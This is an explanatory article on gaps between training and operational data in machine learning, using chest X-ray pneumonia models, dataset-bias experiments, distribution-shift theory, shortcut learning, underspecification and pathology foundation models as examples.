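# Gaps between AI training data and real operating data, and the rare cases that benchmarks leave out

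## What training data, operational data and corner cases are

In machine learning, engineers collect examples with known answers, called training data, and adjust a model until its outputs match those answers. The model is a mathematical function with many tunable numbers. Once in use, it receives other inputs, called operational data, which come without answers. A domain gap is any systematic difference between the training data and the operational data that can affect the model's output.

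A new camera, an older group of patients or a snowstorm can create a domain gap. Some gaps are harmless, but others cause errors that tests before release did not reveal. This matters most in fields such as medicine and driving, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

### A chest X-ray model moves to a second hospital

Chest X-rays are a convenient example because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them and researchers have repeatedly trained models on one hospital's images and tested them on another's. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

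Mount Sinai's patients and equipment shaped its dataset before any model was trained on it. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. All of Indiana's images came from outpatients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

Part of that difference arose at the next step, labelling. Nobody has time to re-read 100,000 X-rays, so software usually extracts the answers from the radiologists' written reports. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 Mount Sinai reports by hand, fitted a text program to them and let it label the rest. It counted a report as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Such programs also make plain mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of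 Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that finds nothing "to suggest pneumonia" and that the labelling software filed under pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to check 240 images from two large public collections, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. (The sample held equal numbers of each finding, so the error rate across the whole collections may well be lower.)

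Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and split the patients, using 70% to fit the model, 10% to choose its settings and 20% as a held-out test set. A held-out test set comes from the same collection as the training data but is not used in training. The model reached an AUC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai's held-out test set. AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

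External validation means testing a model on data from a place, device or population that supplied none of its training data. When the Mount Sinai model was tested this way, its AUC fell to 0.717 on NIH images. It was 0.756 on Indiana's images, but only 39 of those had pneumonia, too few to tell a real fall from chance.

### From a score to an alarm

The model's output is a score, and a hospital needs a yes or a no. Six terms describe what happens in between:

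- The decision threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves alone.
- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags, or one minus the specificity.
- Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease.
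- Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have it.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately at each hospital so that sensitivity was about 95%. At Mount Sinai precision was 0.482, so about half of the alarms were correct. At NIH it was 0.014, or about one correct alarm in seventy. Specificity was also lower at NIH, at 0.175 compared with 0.432 at Mount Sinai, but that explains little of the drop in precision. If specificity had stayed at 0.432, then of every 1,000 NIH images the model would have correctly flagged about 11 of the 12 with pneumonia and wrongly flagged about 560 of the others, a precision of about 0.02.

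A hospital that adopts a model will often adopt its threshold too, and thresholds tend to work poorly at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a network trained on NIH images kept most of its ranking ability on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford: average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. Yet its sensitivity for edema, which is fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. Patients with edema still tended to score higher than patients without it, but nearly all of them now scored below the threshold. Rafferty and Rajan had the opposite problem with one of their networks. With its thresholds fixed on NIH images, it flagged almost everyone in a Boston collection (sensitivity 0.999, specificity 0.001).

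The two studies produced different rankings. When moved from NIH to Stanford data, as in the other study, one of Rafferty and Rajan's networks dropped from an AUC of 0.921 to 0.516, barely better than guessing. Since the hospitals are the same, the difference probably comes from which findings and images each study used and how it trained its networks. It seems unwise to quote a single figure for how much performance a model loses between two hospitals.

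### The assumption behind ordinary testing

A held-out score predicts later performance only if test cases and future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input, together with its correct answer, has the same probability in both. The test set is then a random sample of future cases, and the score is off only by sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. If the distributions differ, more test cases from Mount Sinai improve the estimate for Mount Sinai but not for Maryland. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

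In a study, the training and test data come from the same distribution because the researchers shuffle one collection and split it. Training and operating data seldom match this way, because people assemble collections from what they can get. Rafferty and Rajan point out that each of the four big public chest X-ray collections comes from a single hospital or health system, and that one of them is weighted towards intensive care. The images also become dated. The Stanford collection covers 2002 to 2017, but any model fitted to it is used on X-rays from later years.

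Researchers know this and often test on a convenient split anyway. *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for documenting medical image collections, lists this as a common limitation of studies where models outline organs or lesions. Public benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare methods, rest on the same assumption. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* treats a benchmark as an imperfect model of the real world.

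External validation deliberately drops the assumption, but a lower score at a new hospital may mean only that the patients there are different. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes scoring the model separately on the outside patients who resemble those it was trained on. If the drop mostly disappears for them, the different mix of patients caused it. At one hospital in that study, much of the drop remained, a sign that the model was less reliable than its internal test had suggested. Scores can also rise, as they did for the NIH network in the saliency-map study, which went from 0.829 to 0.893 on a different set of findings in VinDr-CXR, an outside collection with cleaner labels. Some of the network's apparent errors on the NIH data were therefore probably errors in the labels.

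### Changed proportions, changed recordings and new kinds of case

Three situations hide behind the phrase "different data", and they call for different responses.

Operating data can contain the same kinds of cases as training data, but in different proportions. Pneumonia is the same disease in Maryland as in New York, but it is less common in the NIH images than in the New York ones. A model may have learned everything it needs to recognize the disease and still have the wrong threshold for the new site, and its users may have the wrong expectations.

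A familiar case can also be recorded differently. Within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white. A radiologist adjusts to this quickly, but a model has only the pixel values, all of which have changed. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

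A case may also be of a kind that the training data never contained. Rafferty and Rajan list children among the patients underrepresented in public chest X-ray collections. A model trained only on adults would have learned nothing about infants' chests, and resetting its threshold would not fix that. Its held-out test set would contain no infants either, so the test score could not reveal the problem.

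In real moves between sites, these situations occur together. The proportions, the machines and the labelling rules all differed between Mount Sinai and NIH, so the fall in AUC alone does not show how much each contributed.

A subgroup is a part of the data that shares a trait, such as skin tone, age, dialect or type of disease. Patients under 40, for instance, accounted for 6.3% of the images that Rafferty and Rajan took from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A corner case is a rare object, event or combination of conditions that a system handles badly or that nobody has tested it on. The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. If 500 different oddities each occur in one X-ray out of 10,000, about one X-ray in twenty contains an oddity.

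Rare cases are hard even to label. Hernias appear in 227 of the 112,120 NIH images. At Mount Sinai, so few reports were positive for hernia that the text program could not learn to recognise them, and Zech and colleagues searched for the word "hernia" instead.

### "Name That Dataset"

Computer-vision researchers encountered the domain gap well before hospitals did. If every large photo collection were a fair sample of the visible world, nobody could tell one collection from another. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested this with a task called "Name That Dataset". The researchers took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections and trained a simple classifier to identify the source. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, against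 20% by chance. One collection had many side views, and another had many racing cars.

They suggested several causes: collectors favour certain scenes, photographers frame objects in similar ways, annotators use different words for the same thing, and each collection has its own narrow sample of things that are not cars. When they trained car classifiers on one collection, average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 53.4% in tests on the same collection to 27.5% in tests on others.

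Over the next decade, collections grew to hundreds of millions of images or more, partly in the hope of escaping such bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a modern neural network and three of these collections, all gathered from the web. The network named the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, got 45.4% right. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets from a single collection, and the network did no better than chance on new images, so it had found real differences between the original three. Its accuracy stayed between 68% and 81% after they blurred the images, added noise, altered the colours or cut the resolution, and they argued from this that it was using more than low-level traces.

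Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking an image to a standard size leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. They fed a trained network 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures, each 100 pixels square, a size typical of the DataComp collection. The network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. They then used software to group real images by content, without labels showing which collection each came from, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

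The textures are strong evidence, but the sorting is weaker because it finds only the most prominent groupings, and a simple classifier given the collection names scored 67% on the same content features. So much of the 84.7% probably comes from image processing, and it is unsettled how much of the rest reflects content.

In medicine, traces of processing are as worrying as differences in content. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) tested whether networks could identify which of four chest X-ray collections an image came from, after converting all the images to the same format and size. The best network scored about 99% even when it could see only the heart and lungs. Shuffling every pixel destroys the anatomy and leaves only the mix of brightness values, but the network still scored above 57%, against 25% for guessing.

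A model that can recognise the hospital can use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in use. Treatment also leaves such cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays of collapsed lungs that often show the chest tube a doctor inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who don't have one yet.

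Zech and colleagues' network recognised 99.95% of NIH images as coming from NIH, partly by using a metal marker that technicians place in the corner. On a mixed set of NIH and Mount Sinai images, ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The team then built training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When prevalence was 5% at both, the model's AUC was 0.739 on its own mixed test set and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

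## How a change in the data lowers accuracy

A model learns from pairs: an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and its correct answer y, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The bar means "given". In the first split, p(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) is the chance of pneumonia given the image. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and p(x|y) is how often each kind of image occurs among patients with pneumonia or among those without it.

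Let p stand for the training data and q for the operational data. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, gives the usual scheme, which sorts changes by the factor that moves:

- Covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). Images of elderly chests become more common, but any given image is as likely as before to mean pneumonia.
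- Label shift: q(y) differs from p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Pneumonia becomes more common in winter and looks the same as in summer.
- Concept shift: q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Mount Sinai's labelling program counted a possible pneumonia as pneumonia more readily than the NIH's did, so two identical images could get different answers.

These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so a change in prevalence, p(y), also changes the chance of pneumonia given the image, p(y|x). It helps to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in p(y|x) that prevalence alone does not explain.

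### Label shift: the same model at two prevalences

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Under pure label shift both figures stay the same wherever the model goes, because each describes patients of one class, and patients of each class look as they did before. Here is what happens to 10,000 patients:

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
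| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | about 95% |

At 1% prevalence, the model's precision falls sharply but its accuracy rises, because it correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 90% of sick ones, and nearly everyone is healthy. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the move had gone well.

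If the model's probabilities are reliable, a hospital can correct them for its own prevalence. Suppose the model, fitted at 50% prevalence, gives a patient a 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1, but only 1% of the hospital's patients have the disease. The odds before anyone looks at the image are then 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the hospital divides the model's odds by 99. This gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

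This works only if prevalence is all that changed, and AUC offers a partial check. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. Allowing for sampling error, the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC between 0.793 and 0.812 at Mount Sinai and between 0.687 and 0.746 at NIH. The ranges do not overlap, so something besides prevalence must have differed, either in the images or in what counted as pneumonia.

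*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) varied class frequencies and input noise separately in the training data, then measured accuracy on an unchanged test set. Changing the class frequencies lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Moderate noise lowered it by about 2 points, and slightly stronger noise caused severe failures that varied a lot from run to run. Label shift can still do harm that accuracy does not reflect, as the table above shows. The changes in frequency were also fairly mild, since a fall from 50% to 1% prevalence is at least twice as large, on the study's scale, as any change it tested.

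### Covariate shift: reweighting the cases

Under covariate shift, the training data contain the information needed to estimate the error in use, but in the wrong proportions. Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on a case, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss in use is

Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

Covariate shift means that p(y|x) can replace q(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

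Σ p(x) p(y|x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

This is an average over the training distribution with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). The technique is called importance weighting. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, traces it to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and Sugiyama and colleagues in 2007. The same weights can be used in training so that the model fits the mix of cases it will be used on.

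Suppose 90% of the training patients are under 65, and the model errs on 4% of them and 20% of the older patients. Its average error rate is 5.6%. To match a clinic where half the patients are older, each younger training case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 12%, which is what the clinic should expect.

Reweighting the cases makes estimates less precise. Older patients are a tenth of the training cases but now carry half the weight, so an average over 1,000 weighted cases is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 360.

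Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for images, but the weights require only their ratio. Engineers can estimate it without any diagnoses by mixing equal numbers of training and operational images and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being operational, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The method fails where the training data have no examples at all. If p(x) is zero for infants, the weight requires a division by zero, and in any case there is no infant in the training set to carry it. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, therefore state two conditions: p(y|x) must stay the same, and every input that can occur in use must be possible in training. They call these strong assumptions and note that no statistical test can confirm the first. (Without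 answers from the new site, nobody can see whether p(y|x) moved.)

Chest X-rays nearly violate the second condition everywhere. Networks can distinguish NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost without error, so a classifier trained to estimate the weights would give nearly every Mount Sinai image a weight close to zero. Weighting by a few coarse traits, such as age and ward, is more realistic, but it corrects only for differences in those traits.

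Missing examples also make the definitions of covariate and concept shift ambiguous. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that for inputs with zero probability in the training distribution, p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting that distribution. If the training data contained no infants, for example, we cannot say whether the relation between image and disease changed for them, because there is no earlier relation to compare. Chen and Xia propose pairing each operational input with nearby training inputs and comparing the answers within pairs. This makes the change measurable, but the result depends on how "nearby" is defined.

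### Concept shift, and how common it is

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a model's loss of accuracy into the part caused by a new mix of cases and the part caused by a changed relation between cases and answers. The first step changes the mix but keeps the old error rate for each kind of case, and the second step changes the error rates. In the clinic example, if the error rate for older patients rose from 20% in training to 26% at the clinic, the total error would be 15%. The new mix would account for 6.4 points of the 9.4-point rise, and the changed relation for the other 3.

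*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the loss of accuracy in this way for tabular data, which are rows of recorded facts such as census answers. It compares two places only on the kinds of people found in both, because p(y|x) is undefined where a kind of person is absent. Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of the 169 moves between places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 80%).

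One task was to predict from census answers whether someone earns more than $50,000. When a model trained on Californians was used in Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept shift explained 89% of that. People with the same education and type of job earn different amounts in the two places. A taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá lost 16.1 points, all explained by concept shift. By contrast, when the change was over time, from 2010 to 2017, a health-insurance model lost 6.4 points, and concept shift explained only 13% of that.

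These results come from five datasets, most of them American, and from moves between places with very different economies. They probably do not apply to photographs. Liu and colleagues observe that people label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture usually contains what determines the answer. A census form, by contrast, leaves out most of what determines income. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction between vision and tabular data. Medical images seem to fall in between, since their labels often come from reports written by people who knew more than the image shows.

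Results on other tabular data are more mixed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classified the shift in four of eight business-record tasks as mainly covariate shift, and in the other four as both covariate and concept shift. Accuracy rose on the later data in six of the eight tasks, by 63.4 points in one case. According to the study, this can happen when common classes become more common, so the direction of a change in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a shift occurred.

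*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses a hidden variable that differs between places to explain why the kinds of shift so often occur together. If the variable directly affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the answer, the result is covariate shift. If it directly affects only the answer, and the answer determines the inputs, the result is label shift. Usually it affects both, and then every factor of the joint distribution can change at once.

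In one simulation, the answer rises with the input within every place, but places with higher inputs have lower answers overall. A model fitted to the pooled data predicted that the answer falls as the input rises. Models trained with three methods designed to cope with new domains made similar errors. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions.

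Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on which variables the data include. Adding the local cost of living to the census data would turn some of the concept shift between California and Puerto Rico into covariate shift. But a model trained only on Californians still couldn't learn to adjust for Puerto Rico's cost of living, because its training data would contain no Puerto Rican values of that variable.

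### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in a new domain that does not require p(y|x) to stay the same. It covers yes-or-no tasks and any model h from a set of candidates, for instance every possible setting of one network's parameters:

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + d/2 + λ

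There is a further term for estimating d from limited samples.

The divergence d measures how different the training inputs are from the operational inputs. It is based on how often two candidate models disagree with each other on each set of inputs. For the pair of candidates whose disagreement rates differ most between the two sets, d is twice that difference, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that any single candidate achieves.

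The proof is short:

1. In use, h can be wrong only where the best joint candidate is wrong or where h disagrees with it.
2. The rate of disagreement in use exceeds the rate in training by at most d/2.
3. In training, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up gives the training error of h, plus d/2, plus the best candidate's errors in both domains.

Concept shift raises λ. If the same image means pneumonia at one hospital and no pneumonia at the other, no single model can be right at both, so λ is large however similar the images look. Making two domains look alike, as several training methods try to do, therefore lowers d without guaranteeing a lower error.

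The limit is nearly useless for predicting how far a modern network's accuracy will fall. One reason is that d reflects the worst pair of candidates, which may differ over something irrelevant to the task. Ben-David and colleagues show that training a classifier to tell the domains apart gives an estimate of a closely related divergence. The better the classifier does, the higher the estimate. A classifier can tell NIH and Mount Sinai apart almost perfectly, so d is close to 2 and d/2 is close to 1. The limit on the error is then about 100% plus the theorem's other terms, while the measured fall in AUC was 0.085.

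The sampling term is worse because it grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension tends to exceed the number of parameters, and the pneumonia network had 6,963,081 of them. Even if the VC dimension only equalled that number, 22,000 images from each hospital would give a sampling term of about 330, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. And λ cannot be known without labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with that data could measure the error there directly.

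Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 limits of this type and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed one in full. They then computed four adapted versions for networks that classified digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four came out above 1. Some dropped below 1 after the researchers used part of the training data to set a starting point for the calculation, and the tightest one they could compute from the available data used importance weights. This is progress, but it depends on assuming unchanged p(y|x) and full overlap, the assumptions most in doubt when a model moves to a new setting. The theorem is more useful as a list of possible sources of extra error.

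### Shortcuts and the 2018 pneumonia study

The theory so far treats the model as given, but the cues the model has learned also matter. The study by Zech and colleagues remains a standard example. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites it as evidence that a good benchmark score can rest on the wrong cues.

Besides the single-hospital models, Zech and colleagues trained one on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. These are the AUCs:

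| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both, pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the joint model scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on its two halves. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between sick patients from one hospital and healthy patients from the other. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, so most of the sick patients came from there and most of the healthy ones from NIH. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons that make up the pooled AUC pair a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a model can get all of these right by recognising the hospital.

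When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. So removing the metal marker in the corner would not have hidden which hospital an image came from.

Shortcuts can exist inside one hospital too. A network correctly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). A model that used this difference would score higher on a held-out test set from Mount Sinai. Mukundan and colleagues note more generally that splitting one dataset at random can leave the same artefact in both parts.

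The study's evidence of harm is limited. The joint model did no worse within each hospital than the single-hospital models, within sampling error, and its Indiana score was the highest of the three. In the natural data, the shortcut mostly inflated the pooled score. The evidence that it lowers performance elsewhere comes from the experiment with artificial prevalences. There, the Indiana AUC fell as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the uncertainty ranges before and after the fall overlap.

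Later work supports the mechanism, but the size of the drop varies widely. Networks still identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly. In the recent transfers from NIH to Stanford described earlier, performance fell slightly in some cases and to near chance in others. In 2023, *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reported an AUC of 0.995, and 0.984 in a second group of patients. Also in 2023, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared results on a public collection from Guangzhou with results from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was up to 0.19 lower in Hainan. The largest fall was for viral pneumonia. Hainan's labels also drew on laboratory tests for the pathogen, which may have made the task harder, so the fall is not clear evidence of a shortcut.

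*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that models use shortcuts even when the real signal is perfect. In one test, a classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, which it could do without error from shape alone. It also received an input that stood for background colour and usually matched the class. The more often the colour matched the class in training, the less accurate the classifier was when that match was reversed in testing.

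The researchers identify two reasons why classifiers rely on the background, which are easiest to see with photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. The first is geometric. The classifiers they studied tend towards the solution with the smallest weights, and separating thousands of varied animals by shape requires large weights. If the background already sorts most of the pictures, the classifier needs shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass, and the weights are smaller overall. The second is statistical. Early in training, using the background quickly reduces the average error, and the weight given to the background then shrinks so slowly that training usually ends before it disappears. When the researchers removed both causes from their simple tasks, the classifiers did not use the background.

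### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure favours the models that will also work in other settings, so small chance differences determine which one it produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It differs from shortcut learning, because every model trained on the same data should learn a shortcut that improves the test score.

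Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Cases initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that rate can be determined from the first weeks of data, however much is collected. The rate is 0.3 both when β is 1.3 and D is 1 and when β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions therefore fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infected in the first and about 40% in the second.

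To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do. On average, any two networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

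Differences between seeds do not explain most of the drop in accuracy. All 50 networks did worse on the pixelated images, where average accuracy was 19.7%, about 56 points below the ordinary score. Underspecification explains the variation around that average. D'Amour and colleagues do consider changing the seed a conservative test, because it produces only some of the models that the procedure could have produced.

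When average accuracy holds up on new data, the spread between models can matter more. In one genetics example, researchers built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure, each using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their results varied much more on other participants. The correlation between the versions' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the version that did best on British participants would have been close to picking at random for everyone else.

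They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, AUC varied more between networks than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample only partly explains the increase. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have used the standard test results to choose between them.

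## Differences between sensors and recording equipment

A network receives only the numbers that a device produces when it records tissue, a road or a patient. The device produces these numbers in several steps, and two devices can differ at each step.

### From the object to the numbers

A digital camera's lens gathers light and blurs it slightly, and each sensor cell counts the photons that reach it during the exposure. A longer exposure raises the count until the cell is full, after which everything brighter comes out equally white, which is one reason glare can blind a camera. Each cell measures only red, green or blue, so software fills in the other two colours, adjusts the contrast and usually compresses the file. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each, which leaves faint edges along the same grid in every image.

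A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs a cross-section from those measurements. A sharper or smoother reconstruction setting changes the texture of bone in the image, even when the scan is the same.

Pathology images take especially many steps to produce. Technicians preserve a piece of tissue, cut a very thin slice and stain it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope. The share of light that gets through a stained spot is 10^(−A), where the absorbance A is proportional to the amount of dye. If one laboratory's nuclei have an absorbance of 0.3, half the light gets through, and the pixel value is about 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a laboratory where nuclei take up 50% more dye, the same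 nucleus has an absorbance of 0.45 and a pixel value of about 90.

Scanners also introduce differences between slide images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) describes lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, scanned on three scanner models whose pixels cover 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25 micrometres of tissue. A nucleus 10 micrometres wide therefore spans about 43 pixels on one scanner and 40 on another. A pathologist would hardly notice this difference in scale, but a network can learn it because it is the same in every slide from a given scanner.

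### Why pathology models learn the laboratory

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In pathology, it turns a small square of a slide, called a patch, into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with far fewer labelled slides than it would otherwise need.

Most of these models are trained without diagnoses. In one common method, the network learns to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same image. The crops share the same tissue, stain and scanner, so the network can match them by colour and sharpness as well as by cell shape. Engineers artificially vary the colours during training to make colour a less useful cue, but this only partly works.

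de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much of the laboratory remains in the embeddings of ten public models. They took slides of five cancer types from five medical centres, using the 20 combinations of cancer and centre for which a large public archive had enough material. Ten slides per combination and ten patches per slide gave 2,000 patches.

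A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, correctly identified the cancer type for 83% of patches and the centre for 99.3%. Classifiers trained on the other foundation models' embeddings also identified the centre more reliably than the cancer type. With an eleventh network, a small one designed to resist such differences, accuracy on the centre was only 69%, but accuracy on cancer type was 49%.

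### The robustness index

A classifier that can find the centre in an embedding does not show that the centre matters for other tasks. de Jong and colleagues therefore looked at which patches the models place close together. For each patch they found the 50 nearest others, then divided one total by another:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

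Both totals count neighbours across all patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. An index below 1 means that the centre affects the arrangement of patches more than the cancer type does.

Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, its predecessor Phikon 0.84, and Virchow and UNI2-h both 0.93. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, and its score of 1.2 is still modest. A model that arranged the patches at random would score about 1, because two randomly chosen patches in this collection share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre equally often. The index is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

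To connect the index to mistakes, de Jong and colleagues classified patches by a vote of their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. They restricted this to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so that 20% of the misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. (This is a share of misleading neighbours. It doesn't mean that 95% of the model's errors would disappear if the centres were identical.)

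A trained classifier might learn to ignore the parts of the embedding that record the centre, which a vote of neighbours cannot do. Logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, tended to fail on the same patches that the neighbour vote got wrong because of the centre. That suggests the centre also misleads trained classifiers, although some patches may be hard for any method.

### PathoROB and the size of the training set

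PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres in three datasets. Its index has the same name but a different scale. As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain, it drops neighbours that share both tissue class and centre with the patch, and those that share neither, because they cannot show which of the two brought them close. Among the rest, it gives the share that match in tissue class:

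PathoROB index = same class, other centre / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

If 25 of the 50 neighbours in the earlier example share both the cancer type and the centre, then 5 share only the cancer type and 15 share only the centre. The PathoROB index is therefore 5/20, or 0.25. The same neighbourhood scored 0.75 on the old scale. The new scale runs from 0 to 1, and its break-even point is 0.5 instead of 1.

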